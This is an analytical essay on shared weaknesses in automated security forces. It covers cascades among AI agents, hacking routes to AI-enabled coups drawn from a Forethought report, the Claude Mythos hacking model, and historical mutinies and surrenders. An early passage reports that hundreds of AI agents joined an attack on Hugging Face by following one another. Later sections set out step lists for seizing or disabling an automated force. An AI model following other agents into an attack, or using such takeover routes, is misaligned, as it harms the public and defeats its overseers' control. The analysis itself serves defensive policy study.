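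AI agents that read one another's messages can influence each other in looser ways. Reid and colleagues list false consensus among the risks. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. An agent can follow the others without being frightened, simply by taking their behaviour as evidence of what it should do.

### Stopping a cascade and stopping a shared flaw

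A cascade takes time because each unit has to learn what others have done before it reacts, and a convincing signal can reverse the cascade during that time. Singh credits King Juan Carlos with defeating the Spanish coup of 1981 by appearing on television in uniform to oppose it. On 20 July 1944, after German officers had tried to kill Hitler, the radio announced that he was alive. Orbach recounts that even people who had supported the plot then began to desert it. During the Japanese coup attempt of 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The rebels' soldiers deserted them over the following days.

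Such signals work best if everyone receives them and knows that the others have too. Singh doubts that social media can fully replace television, because a Twitter post reaches many people, but privately. Their content also matters. In Lehmann and Zhukov's model, soldiers who learn that some men left and the army survived become more confident in the army. If they also learn how many left, the number may frighten them enough to cancel that gain in confidence.

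A shared software flaw can disable units that are not communicating with each other, and an announcement cannot reverse it. The F-22s whose computers failed at the International Date Line would have had the same failure in radio silence. A warning helps only the machines that have not yet encountered the condition that triggers the flaw. Somebody must find the cause before the machines that have already failed can be repaired. By contrast, if a rumour makes soldiers abandon their barracks, the appearance of a trusted general may end the panic, even if nobody ever learns who started the rumour.

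However, this difference depends on speed. The Japanese revolt lasted about four days, which gave the emperor and his generals time to act. A cascade among machines could run as fast as Scharre's flash war and finish before anyone noticed the first failure. To have a chance of stopping one, designers would have to slow the machines' reactions to each other or limit how much one machine's behaviour can change another's.

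## The view that a shared weakness limits a tyrant

A ruler whose soldiers might all desert at once has a reason to replace them with machines. If the machines are identical, however, a single flaw could disable the whole force. On an optimistic view, this risk helps his subjects. A dictator who knows that his police could stop working overnight may treat people more carefully. If he doesn't, his opponents can disable all the robots with an attack that works on one.

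No author appears to have made this argument in full, but it can be assembled from writers who each discuss one side of the trade-off. The political scientist Heather Roff described what the ruler gains in Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog on international relations. She starts from the theory that leaders stay in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support they need. A ruler who governs by violence has to keep the people who commit it content, with money, status or other favours. Autonomous weapons would spare him that expense and worry. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, extends the point to AI that could replace soldiers and officials, and warns that a ruler's grip on power could become "unprecedentedly stable".

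The legal theorist Veitch comes closest to stating this view. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He argues that hackers can reach them from abroad, and that the state cannot control AI agents through fear of prison or loyalty to the nation or the Party. He adds that automation would leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. Veitch is not writing about armies, and only his point about hackers concerns a weakness that many machines might share. The lack of loyalty could even help a ruler, because a robot with no feelings about the Party could not come to hate it.

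Put together, the argument requires the ruler's opponents to do four things:

1. Find a flaw that every unit shares.
2. Keep it secret until they need it.
3. Use it at a moment when the loss of the force decides the outcome.
4. Take the streets, the ministries and the robot depots before the ruler's engineers restore the force.

The chances of these four steps multiply. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan works one time in 16, and even at 80% per step it fails more often than not. But the ruler only has to lose once, and if ten groups tried independently, each with a one in 16 chance, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one succeeded. The first failure would probably warn the ruler, though, and lower the other groups' chances.

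### Hackers against their own governments

No opposition movement has had an automated army to attack. The closest precedents are attacks on computers that human forces rely on, and the best known are by the Belarusian Cyber Partisans. The group formed during protests against President Alexander Lukashenko and, according to NDTV, claims 20 to 30 members from the country's IT community. *Hacking group claims control of Belarusian railroads* (2022) reports that in 2021 the group obtained tapped phone calls and internal documents about the government's efforts to crush dissent. The leak exposed the security services but did not stop them from working.

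On 24 January 2022 the Cyber Partisans announced that they had encrypted servers, databases and workstations of Belarus's state railway, which was carrying Russian troops into the country. They offered to return the keys if the government freed 50 political prisoners in need of medical care and kept Russian troops out of Belarus, according to The Record's *Cyber Partisans hacktivists claim credit for cyberattack on Belarusian Railways*. This is the clearest example so far of domestic opponents using a hack to demand concessions from a government.

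The intrusion achieved little. RFE/RL reported that the railway called it minor and admitted only to slower electronic ticketing. Online booking was still not fully working when Charter 97 published *Belarusian Railway Has Not Still Recovered from the Blow by ‘Cyber Partisans’*, but the hackers had not meant to disrupt passengers and said they were trying to fix booking themselves. The Russian troops stayed in Belarus and invaded Ukraine from bases there a month later.

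Within days of the invasion the group attacked the railway again, this time to delay the troops. A former railway worker reported that train systems in Minsk and Orsha were "paralyzed". Fortune (2022) noted that Bloomberg News could not verify the group's claims, so the extent and duration of the disruption are uncertain.

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali (Ali's Justice) leaked security-camera footage from Evin, a Tehran prison notorious for its treatment of political detainees. *Leaked footage shows grim conditions in Iran's Evin prison* (Arab News, 2021) describes one clip in which the control-room monitors go dark one by one and then flash the word "Cyberattack", while guards film the screens and make urgent calls. Amnesty International analysed 16 of the leaked clips and found evidence of beatings, sexual harassment and deliberate neglect. The head of Iran's prison service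 made a rare admission of responsibility.

How long the control room took to recover is unknown. But losing the monitors would not have unlocked the cells, and the guards were still in the building. The hackers may have been domestic opponents, but that is an assumption based on the group's description of itself, which outsiders could not easily check.

These attacks probably understate what an exploit could do to a robot force. People still drove the Belarusian trains and guarded the Iranian prisoners, so they could carry on without the computers, but a fully automated force would have no people to take over. The attacks are also a fair sample of what citizens have managed against their own states, however, and none of them put a police or army unit out of action.

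### Finding a flaw and keeping it

Citizens are badly placed to find the flaw. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers who might take over an AI-controlled military and names foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, and those already in power. A foreign intelligence service can buy or capture a drone and take it apart, and the maker's engineers have the source code. A protest movement may have neither a drone to examine nor the code unless an insider helps.

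AI models that find software flaws by themselves could narrow the gap in skill, but access to them is unequal too. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of this ability, and gave selected companies access so they could repair their own systems first.

A shared weakness may not limit a tyrant if a foreign state holds the exploit. The ruler then has a reason to please that state, which may not care how he treats his subjects.

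A flaw may also be removed before the opposition can use it. If there is a 20% chance each year that a tester finds it or a routine update happens to remove it, a flaw the opposition discovers today has only about a one in three chance of still working in five years. One repair can reach every unit, as the defenders of monoculture pointed out.

Holders of an exploit may not have the patience to wait. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes war games in which military officers, officials and academics played out a crisis between nuclear powers. Many of the players who could exploit a cyber flaw in the other side's nuclear command system did so. An activist who expects to be arrested any day would presumably feel even more pressure to act early.

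The flaw is also hard to use as a threat. The ruler can dismiss an unproven threat as a bluff, but opponents who prove that they have an exploit show his engineers where to look. The Cyber Partisans claimed that they could have shut down the railway's signals but chose not to, which RFE/RL could not verify. The screenshots they posted to show how deep their access went may also have helped the railway shut them out.

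Attackers who encrypt a system first and bargain afterwards avoid this difficulty, because the damage proves what they can do. Their leverage lasts until the victim restores the system or decides to live without it. A dictator can do without electronic tickets for a long time but not without his police, so the same tactic might work much better against an automated force, provided he has no backups.

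### The hours after the machines stop

A break-in does not help an uprising by itself. The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison* reports that the Evin hackers said they had broken in months before the leak, and Iran's government had kept quiet about it. To help an uprising, an exploit has to disable the security forces' systems while the crowd is outside. Somebody must therefore tell the organisers the date in advance, and everyone who knows it is a possible informer. Desertion has less of this problem, because each soldier who leaves signals to the next that he can leave too.

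The opponents then have to take control before the engineers restart the robots. If occupying the ministries and depots takes six hours and restarting the robots takes four, the robots will be as obedient as before while the rebels are still in the open. The regime has no comparable way to restore the obedience of soldiers who have joined the crowd.

A stoppage also helps whoever still has working weapons, and that may not be the protesters. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, argues in the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of a military could be enough for a coup if the other nine tenths do nothing. A general with one loyal battalion would be better placed to exploit a day when the robots stop working than a hundred thousand unarmed protesters.

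The crowd has a better chance if the force is only partly automated. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup join the side they expect to win. The ruler would struggle to explain away a square full of motionless police robots on television, and the remaining human units might conclude that he was finished. In that case the exploit would bring him down by starting a mutiny.

A ruler can reduce the risk of attackers taking over his robots by disconnecting them. The World Economic Forum's *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots* (2016) is too optimistic in arguing that robots without any outside communication should be immune to hacking once deployed. *Out of the Loop Again* cites Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, as evidence that cutting a system off from the internet does not reliably keep attackers out. Disconnection also has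 a drawback in Scharre's terms, since a robot that cannot receive a malicious order also cannot receive an order to stop, which would increase the damage from wrongful action.

A tyrant can also keep some humans in his security forces. A reader's comment under Roff's essay described riot-control robots that still need remote operators. The operators would be fewer than the riot police they replaced, digital records would make them easier to supervise, and a few armed loyalists could watch many of them in one building. The ruler would have much less to fear from mutiny and would still not rely on software for everything.

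### An exploit compared with a soldier's refusal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a human security force restrains a government. The force can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and either the whole organisation or individual members can refuse particular orders. Soldiers who refuse to shoot at a crowd may still guard the border, so the country keeps its defences while the ruler loses the power he was abusing.

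An exploit in shared software usually stops the robots at the border as well as those in the square. Opponents who care about their country will therefore hesitate to use it, and the ruler can count on that. The Cyber Partisans said in an announcement reproduced by Global Voices (2022) that they had left the railway's automation and security systems alone to avoid emergencies. Sparing those systems also made the attack easier to endure.

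Soldiers are also more likely to refuse an order the more brutal it is, so a ruler can lower his risk by giving milder ones. A software flaw works the same way whether the robots are handing out food or firing on a crowd. A risk that stays the same however he behaves gives him no reason to behave better. Brutality does make more people want to find a flaw, and perhaps more insiders willing to help them, but this link between his behavior and his risk is much weaker. The Cyber Partisans had to create such a link themselves by attaching conditions to the keys.

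Designers could try to build machines that refuse some orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* predicts that armies will resist this because they want machines that extend their will, and adds that a machine would not always be right to refuse. A dictator who controls the machines' software updates could also remove the feature.

### Whether the fear stops anyone from automating

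Suppose a ruler puts his yearly risk of losing power at 3% from a mutiny and 5% from a flaw in a robot force. He keeps his soldiers. If better security cuts the second risk to 1%, he automates, and his chance of losing power within 20 years drops from 46% to 18%. The fear of a flaw restrains him only while the rob
force's security is poor, and he can use the state budget to improve it.

A tyrant could also buy software from several suppliers so that no single flaw disables all his security forces. This would be the software equivalent of counterbalancing, the long-standing practice of keeping rival armed bodies so that none can overthrow the ruler. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers to make coups harder, and the same policy would protect a tyrant.

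It is hard to find evidence of rulers who held back for fear of hackers, although the warnings are not new. When Chinese military researchers showed a prototype of AnBot, a patrol robot with an electric riot-control weapon, security experts warned that hackers could target it, according to Archer's *Real life 'robocops'*.

Fear can also make a ruler harsher. In February 2023 a Belarusian court sentenced two men to 22 years each over physical sabotage of the railways, and a third man to 18 months for failing to report a crime (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023).

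A tyrant would still depend on the people who write the updates, guard the signing keys and look for flaws before an enemy finds them, and those people can refuse or sabotage their work. Part of the risk of mutiny therefore moves from soldiers to engineers. But a few hundred engineers are easier to pay, watch and replace than a hundred thousand soldiers, and they are not a cross-section of the population. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to build secret loyalties into such systems, so those best able to switch off a dictator's army may well prefer to keep it running for their own use.

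## The view that a shared weakness endangers the public

Whether a shared flaw could free people from a tyrant depends on who finds it. Foreign intelligence services, generals and the manufacturer's engineers are better placed to find it than protesters, and any of them might rule worse than the tyrant they overthrow. In a democracy the public has even more to lose, because the flaw threatens a force that answers to elected leaders and courts.

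The machines are also still armed when they malfunction. An update that makes every armed drone mistake civilians for soldiers would kill people, whereas one that crashes every office computer in a city would lose people a day's work.

### Hacking an army to stage a coup

In the Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to seize power with AI. Some of them start with a person who already has a hold over the machines, such as a head of state whom the robots obey personally or a developer who has built secret loyalties into them. An outsider could use the hacking route, which has five steps:

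1. The armed forces widely deploy fully autonomous systems, meaning robots and drones that can completely replace soldiers.
2. One AI project gets so far ahead of its rivals that its models design most of these systems.
3. The models work in a hurry and reuse the same techniques and software, so a few vulnerabilities are enough to compromise the majority of the machines.
4. A small group gains sole use of an AI that hacks far better than anyone else's, and finds those vulnerabilities.
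5. The group attacks many systems at once, disables some and commands the rest.

Buying from many contractors would not necessarily prevent this, because they might all use the leading project's AI to design their products.

The report's example is a president with access to the most advanced hacking AI. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into a wide range of his own army's systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He would need to hack his own army's robots if their designers had built them to refuse illegal orders. Such a safeguard is meant to replace the soldier's conscience, but it protects the public only while nobody can break into the software.

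An attacker does not have to capture most of the force, because a disabled unit cannot resist him. Let c be the share of the force he captures and d the share he disables, which leaves 1 − c − d to fight him. If all units are equally strong, he has the upper hand when

c > 1 − c − d, or 2c + d > 1

Each captured unit counts twice because it leaves one side and joins the other. An attacker who captures 10% of the force must also disable more than 80% of it, and an attacker who disables none of it must capture more than half.

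Human units make it much harder for an attacker to outnumber the rest of the force with captured machines. Suppose 800 of 1,000 units are machines and the other 200 are soldiers, whom no exploit can switch off. Even if the attacker disables every machine he does not capture, he needs more than 200 captured machines to outnumber the soldiers. If half the force is human, he cannot outnumber the soldiers even by capturing every machine, so he needs some of them to stand aside.

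Small groups of soldiers have often seized power. Forethought points out that past coups needed only a few battalions, and sometimes far fewer troops. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 150 overthrew the president of Gabon. The rest of an army may stay out because it fears bloodshed, doesn't understand what is happening until too late, or is slow to move. All three examples come from states with weak institutions, and French troops restored Gabon's president a few days after the coup.

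Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, which the report attributes to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. But a machine that an attacker has switched off can't resist a coup, however loyal it was designed to be, so this protection weakens as a democracy replaces more of its soldiers with machines.

### A coup announced by software

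In another scenario in the report, which involves no robots, an army's officers have come to rely on AI for strategic advice. Most use the same system because it is better than the others. Some senior officers become convinced that the civilian government will ruin national security. They hack the system and use it to tell all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. They then occupy the main government buildings without serious opposition.

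In his AXRP interview, Davidson describes a coup tactic from Singh's book, which Singh calls "making a fact". Plotters call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. When nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. A hacked AI adviser could make the same announcement to every officer separately, and none of them would hear a colleague object.

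But privacy also weakens the message, much as Singh thinks it weakens a Twitter post. A phone call to a trusted colleague, or a loyal general on the evening news, might expose the lie. The scenario is most believable in an army whose officers trust the software more than they trust each other.

### Three harms to the public

A shared weakness could harm the public in three ways, which require different amounts of automation.

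| Harm | What happens | Automation it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Armed units act wrongly at scale | A shared error or a false order makes many units attack the wrong people | Weapons that fire without a person's approval, or operators who approve whatever the software suggests |
| A small group captures the force | Someone commands enough units to impose his will on the country | Fully autonomous machines throughout the military if the group acts alone, and much less if soldiers join it or stand aside |
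| Invasion or disorder while the force is down | A foreign enemy or criminals use the time before the force recovers | No particular level, as long as the force cannot work without the failed system |

Wrongful action is probably the first harm to expect, because a few hundred autonomous drones in an otherwise human army could cause it. Capture by machines alone is the furthest off. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Capture would also last the longest, because a usurper with obedient robots would not have to fear a mutiny.

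The danger during a stoppage depends on whether people can take over. Police officers who lose their radios and dispatch system can still walk the streets, but a city that has replaced its officers with robots has nobody to send. Police strikes give some idea of the disorder that might follow. An accidental stoppage of a few hours is unlikely to bring an invasion, because a foreign army needs longer to prepare, but an enemy that causes the stoppage can have troops waiting at the border.

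### Estimates after Claude Mythos

The summary of Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at about 10% over 30 years. This seems to be Davidson's own estimate, and it covers all the routes he discusses, including secret loyalties. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% a year, although the risk should be lower at first and grow as machines replace soldiers.

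In 2025, an AI with hacking skills far beyond everyone else's was one of the more speculative steps in the argument. In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted an unpublished Anthropic post that described Claude Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos had by itself found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It had also chained several flaws together into single attacks.

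*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong the following month, argues that the hacking route now feels like a near-term threat. Its main reason is that such models reduce the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that can cause targeted political disruption. The coup it considers plausible is less dramatic than a robot army in the capital:

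1. A small group gets early or privileged access to an AI with advanced hacking skills.
2. The group finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times the disruption for a constitutional, electoral, military or succession crisis.
4. The disruption weakens public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate.
5. The group uses its existing political, bureaucratic or security contacts to claim authority.
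6. Defenders struggle because their skills and their knowledge of events are unevenly spread.

The essay claims only that Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible, and it gives no new probability. The later steps, which decide who ends up in power, depend on politics as much as before. A self-described hacker replied in the comments that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that "the exploit itself is rarely the pivotal action". This is a good objection where people still run the government and the army, but it would be much weaker if the army were fully automated, because whoever controlled the software would also control the troops.

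Small Wars Journal (2026) also predicts constant low-level interference with American military networks and logistics rather than a decisive strike. Units would have to work with systems that function but are not fully reliable. That would be a serious problem for a commander, but it would fall far short of a coup.

Another commenter suggested that the countries most at risk are those with weak institutions, a few critical and possibly foreign computer systems, and poor civilian control of the army. This is a guess, but it fits the history of coups by 10 or 60 soldiers. Such countries would probably also import their robots, and might lack access to the AI models that could check the robots for flaws.

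### Why capture is harder than disruption

An attacker can stop a drone by crashing an essential part of its software. Using the drone is harder, because he has to make it accept his orders, keep the owner from taking it back and coordinate it with the other captured drones, all before engineers react.

Mythos has found flaws useful for both purposes. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* mentions one, more than 25 years old, that would let an attacker crash machines running an operating system known for its security. CSIS reports that the model also developed an exploit for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own instructions on someone else's computer. An attacker who can run instructions on a drone's computer still has to learn how to fly the drone and fire its weapons.

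Forethought notes, however, that hacking might allow a head of state to stop other forces from intervening even if he cannot take control of them. A plotter who already has a loyal battalion would then only need to disrupt the other forces.

### Dividing command

Governments could limit the damage by dividing command of the machines, and Forethought proposes two ways to do it. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could command many of them only through human subordinates. Or the machines could act as one large group, but several people would have to approve each order, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones.

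Either arrangement would hinder a general planning a coup and keep a thief with one officer's credentials from taking control of the whole force. But neither offers much protection against a flaw in the shared software, because an attacker who exploits it bypasses the people whose approval he would otherwise need. To contain him, engineers would also have to separate the code, the update servers and the keys, and the army would lose some of the savings that made identical machines attractive.

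The report also suggests a remote off-switch under human control. Engineers would hard-code it so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. If someone seized control of the force, the switch could stop it, which is usually better for the public than leaving it in the captor's hands unless an enemy is about to invade. But a switch that stops every unit is itself a shared weakness, since anyone who steals its keys can disarm the country. Separate switches for separate parts of the force would reduce that risk.

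The report also proposes forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving any insurrection to the human army, though it calls this idea more speculative. A hacker who controls the software might be able to delete such a rule. But under the rule, the country would have to keep enough soldiers to deal with an insurrection, and those soldiers could also resist a captured fleet of autonomous weapons.

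### Hardening the force first

An AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the system's owner. Forethought therefore wants governments and AI companies to use powerful hacking models to secure critical systems before those models spread, with several people monitoring their use. It wants more defenders to get access once the most important systems are safe. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, in which it shared Mythos with companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

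A shared weakness may take too long to fix. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* quotes Anthropic as saying that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. Armies may take even longer to secure their systems because they cannot risk a faulty patch.

Hardening also gives the defenders a list of flaws they could misuse. The essay regards Glasswing as a useful precedent but objects that a private company decides who receives protection. One of its readers asked whether participants might stockpile or sell the flaws they find. An army would have the same problem with its own security team. Until the patches were in place, only that small group would know how to break the force. Several independent teams would be safer than one, because one team might report a flaw that another had kept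 secret.

### Established steps and conjecture

The best-supported step in the hacking argument is that reused software spreads flaws, as worms such as Slammer showed on civilian computers long ago. When Forethought published its report, it was still a forecast that an AI could quickly find many serious flaws, but Mythos has since done this in widely used civilian software. Military software may be harder to attack because outsiders cannot easily get hold of it, or easier because fewer people have checked it.

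Exclusive access is only partly established. Anthropic had a lead and limited who could use the model, but CSIS notes that other leading AI companies have made similar announcements. A lead of a few months is of little use to a plotter if the robot army does not exist yet.

The remaining steps are conjecture. No army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, and no single AI project designs most weapons. Forethought counted three companies that had topped the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models, by April 2025, which suggests the industry is concentrated but not a monopoly. There appears to be no public case of a hacker disabling part of an army's fleet of armed machines and commanding the rest.

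An attacker who managed all this would still have to govern. In the AXRP interview, Davidson recalls a military regime in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government. He expects advanced AI to weaken this check, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate. But the ruler would have to replace more than soldiers. If people still ran the ports, power stations and ministries, a usurper with a captured robot army could face a general strike.

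## How human forces have collapsed, unit by unit or all together

Military history offers a test of Scharre's claim that thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake at once. Researchers have studied how soldiers surrender and how they refuse to fire on their own people. They know much less about how often many soldiers misjudge a situation in the same way, which is the failure Scharre had in mind.

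### Surrender from one battle to the next

The best statistics on collapse are about surrender. Lehmann and Zhukov compiled data on 597 battles from 82 wars between states, fought between 1939 and 2011. They made 1,720 entries, one for each army and each opponent it faced in a battle. Stalingrad, for example, has one entry for Germans fighting Soviets, another for Soviets fighting Germans, and more for Germany's allies, such as Italy. For each entry, they looked up how many soldiers surrendered to that opponent, mostly in an encyclopedia of war casualties. They then took the logarithm of that number to keep a few enormous surrenders from dominating the results.

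They then asked whether more soldiers surrender when others have done so earlier in the same war. In simplified form, their model is

log(number surrendering) = ρ × past surrenders + other factors

where ρ measures how strongly past surrenders predict new ones. They counted past surrenders by the same army and, separately, past surrenders by other armies to the same enemy. One version of the model can give more weight to recent battles, and another to nearby ones. In the 2017 version of the study, when past surrenders rose by one standard deviation, the logged number of soldiers surrendering rose by these fractions of a standard deviation:

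| Whose past surrenders | Weighted by time | Weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same army's | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Other armies' to the same enemy | 0.24 | 0.19 |

None of the four 95% confidence intervals comes near zero. To illustrate the estimates, Lehmann and Zhukov simulated the Soviet army in an average summer battle of the Second World War. If the army had lost no prisoners before, the model predicts that about 69,000 men would surrender. If it had already lost 300,000, roughly the Soviet loss at Smolensk in 1941, the prediction rises to about 297,000. When the 300,000 prisoners come from other armies fighting the same enemy, the rise is smaller, from about 93,000 to 222,000. Soldiers probably hear more about their own army and see its behaviour as a better guide to what their comrades will do.

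The effect also seems to last. In the version weighted by time, the model fitted best when old battles counted nearly as much as recent ones.

These results measure how many men surrender, not the chance that a surrender happens. They link a battle to earlier battles and don't directly measure the link between two soldiers in the same trench, so they aren't the correlation r from the formula for the effective number of units. They are also moderate, so most of the difference between battles presumably has other causes.

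### Rival explanations for surrender

Lehmann and Zhukov discuss ten other explanations. Several, such as training, discipline and ideology, change slowly, and the model accounts for them by giving each army and each war its own baseline. Causes that change slowly are also unlikely to explain a sudden collapse. German troops, for example, began to surrender en masse in 1945 though Nazi ideology had not changed.

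The study could measure some of the other possible causes of surrender directly. National power, type of government and conscription explained almost nothing once the model included past surrenders and the size of the battle. Having more troops at the start of a battle made no clear difference either, although attackers surrendered less than defenders.

Past casualties did not predict surrender when Lehmann and Zhukov used them in the model in place of past surrenders, and neither did the ratio of enemy to friendly casualties. They were testing a more serious objection, that soldiers surrender because they are losing, and an army that has lost one battle tends to lose the next. Japan in the Second World War seems to fit this explanation, since from late 1943 its forces suffered more casualties than they inflicted and more of its soldiers began to surrender.

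That is good evidence against the objection, but casualties are a crude measure of how badly a war is going. An army that has run out of food and fuel might surrender in three battles in a row with few deaths in any of them. Some of the apparent contagion could therefore be common-mode failure, with soldiers surrendering because of a shared cause, though the distinction matters little to the commander who loses them.

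Soldiers are apparently much less inclined to follow their comrades into captivity if they expect to die there. Where the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions on prisoners of war, past surrenders by the same army had an effect of 0.22 to 0.31 on later ones. In the roughly 30% of cases where the enemy had not ratified them, past surrenders had no discernible effect. Surrenders by generals and admirals raised later surrenders among the men of the same army by 0.13 to 0.25, and made other commanders more likely to surrender.

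### Tunisia on 14 January 2011

Refusals to fire on a crowd are harder to count than prisoners, so researchers tend to reconstruct them one at a time. The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin did this for the day Tunisia's dictator, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, lost power after a month of protests. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) describes his hour-by-hour record, which draws on interviews, press reports and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation.

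Gallopin's *Fear, Violence, and Restraint* traces the mutiny to the moment when reserve forces expected to have to kill large numbers of civilians. Officers wanted to avoid a massacre, but each also wanted to be on the same side as his colleagues, and none knew which side that would be. They looked for clues in one another's behaviour, some of which were false. According to the Foundation, the decisive clues came from the commander of an elite unit guarding the Interior Ministry. His messages to the heads of similar units were by turns cryptic, emphatic and misleading, and they set off a series of defections that left the president without protection.

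*How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (Wolf 2024) gives a timeline of Tunisian president Ben Ali's fall, based on 206 court statements and 99 interviews. At about 4:30 p.m., Samir Tarhouni, head of the Antiterrorism Brigade, got a call from his wife, who worked at the airport. She said that Ben Ali was about to leave on his plane. Tarhouni concluded that the regime was finished and went to the airport with a few of his men to arrest the president's in-laws. Ben Ali had gone there only to see his family off. When his head of security heard about Tarhouni, he urged the president to fly with his family and wait abroad for a few hours. The plane left at 5:47. An hour later, the prime minister announced on television that he had taken over.

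The palace was therefore empty 77 minutes after the mistaken phone call. The two accounts disagree about how far the mutiny spread. Wolf writes that the army supported Ben Ali until the end, and that the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of presidential security all tried to stop Tarhouni. Tarhouni also tried to win over the head of another force, who did not believe him at first. In her account, the government gave way more than the troops did. Once Ben Ali was in the air, his ministers judged that supporting him had become dangerous.

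Both accounts treat one officer's actions as decisive and are compatible with a small mutiny, but neither gives the share of the security forces that stopped obeying. Disobedience may also have been wider and less visible, since the court files that Raseef22's *Ben Ali’s Last Flight* quotes mention many officers who deliberately stayed away from their posts. Ben Ali could lose power without losing most of his force, because an hour of doubt about whether it would protect him was enough.

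### Petrograd in 1917 and Beijing in 1989

In Petrograd, the Russian capital, the Volynsky Life-Guards Regiment mutinied in February 1917 rather than keep shooting demonstrators. According to the Foundation's article, the revolt spread rapidly because nearby regiments would not fire on the mutineers. Within about two days the government had lost control of nearly the whole garrison, well over 100,000 men. The regiments lived close together in one city, and each could see and hear what its neighbours were doing.

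China's leaders faced a similar danger in May 1989, when they sent troops to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. Crowds blocked the columns, many soldiers were confused, held back or disobeyed, and the leaders withdrew them. Deng Xiaoping then made clear that he meant to crush the protests, and the army brought in units from remote regions after intense political indoctrination. The Foundation's article argues that this gave the soldiers a common expectation that the protesters would lose. On the night of 3 June, about two weeks after the first attempt, the troops fought their way to the square and killed hundreds of people.

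General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing, and the leadership arrested him. The 38th went in under other officers and played a leading part in the assault. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, note a few reports of soldiers fraternising with protesters, but no intact unit changed sides.

Xu's refusal stayed independent, as Scharre expects of people, and for that reason it failed to save the protesters. The second deployment worked because the leaders controlled what soldiers believed about one another and replaced troops who had spent days among the crowds with troops who had not.

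### Fast collapses and partial ones

Other human forces have failed at very different speeds, and to different degrees. Few of the shares below rest on a proper count.

| Force | Share lost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| French army, 1917 | Unrest in roughly half the divisions, but only some tens of thousands of active mutineers | About two months |
| Libyan army, 2011 | Unknown; many units in the east changed sides, while the best-equipped brigades stayed loyal | About a week in the east; Tripoli held for six months |
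| Syrian army, 2011 onwards | Many individual deserters and few complete units | Spread over years |
| Afghan army and police, 2021 | Practically all of about 300,000 on paper | Nine days from the fall of the first provincial capital to the fall of Kabul |
| Syrian army, late 2024 | Practically all | 11 days from the start of the rebel offensive to Assad's flight |

The two fast collapses, in Afghanistan and Syria, combined a cascade with a shared cause. Afghan garrisons surrendered one after another, often by local agreement, and each surrender left the next garrison with less hope of relief. They also all depended on the United States for air support and for the contractors who maintained Afghanistan's aircraft, and the Americans were leaving. The true share of Afghan forces lost is uncertain because many of the 300,000 personnel existed only on the payroll. Syria's army likewise relied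 on Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, all of which were weakened or busy elsewhere by late 2024.

Syria is especially informative because the same ruler's army failed partially in 2011 and totally in 2024. In 2011 its core held together, and foreign allies later came to its aid. In 2024 soldiers had good reason to think nobody would help them. Whether soldiers expected each other to fight may have mattered more than how many were discontented.

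In France, mutineers mostly refused to join new attacks but continued to hold their trenches, which kept the front intact while the French command dealt with the mutiny. General Pétain suspended the big offensives, improved food and leave, and had a few dozen men shot. Because soldiers who refuse one kind of order can still carry out another, a single figure for the share of the force lost exaggerates the damage.

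Croissant and colleagues studied 40 cases from 1946 to 2014 in which a dictator's police could not contain mostly peaceful protests and the outcome depended on the army. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, abandoned the dictator in 15 and carried out a coup in six. These counts don't show how often armies split, because the study assigns each army a single response and leaves out desertion by individuals. For instance, it counts Libya and Syria in 2011 as repression, although both armies later split. Bou Nassif writes in *Endgames* that such crises can last a few days, as in Romania in 1989, or some months, as in East Germany.

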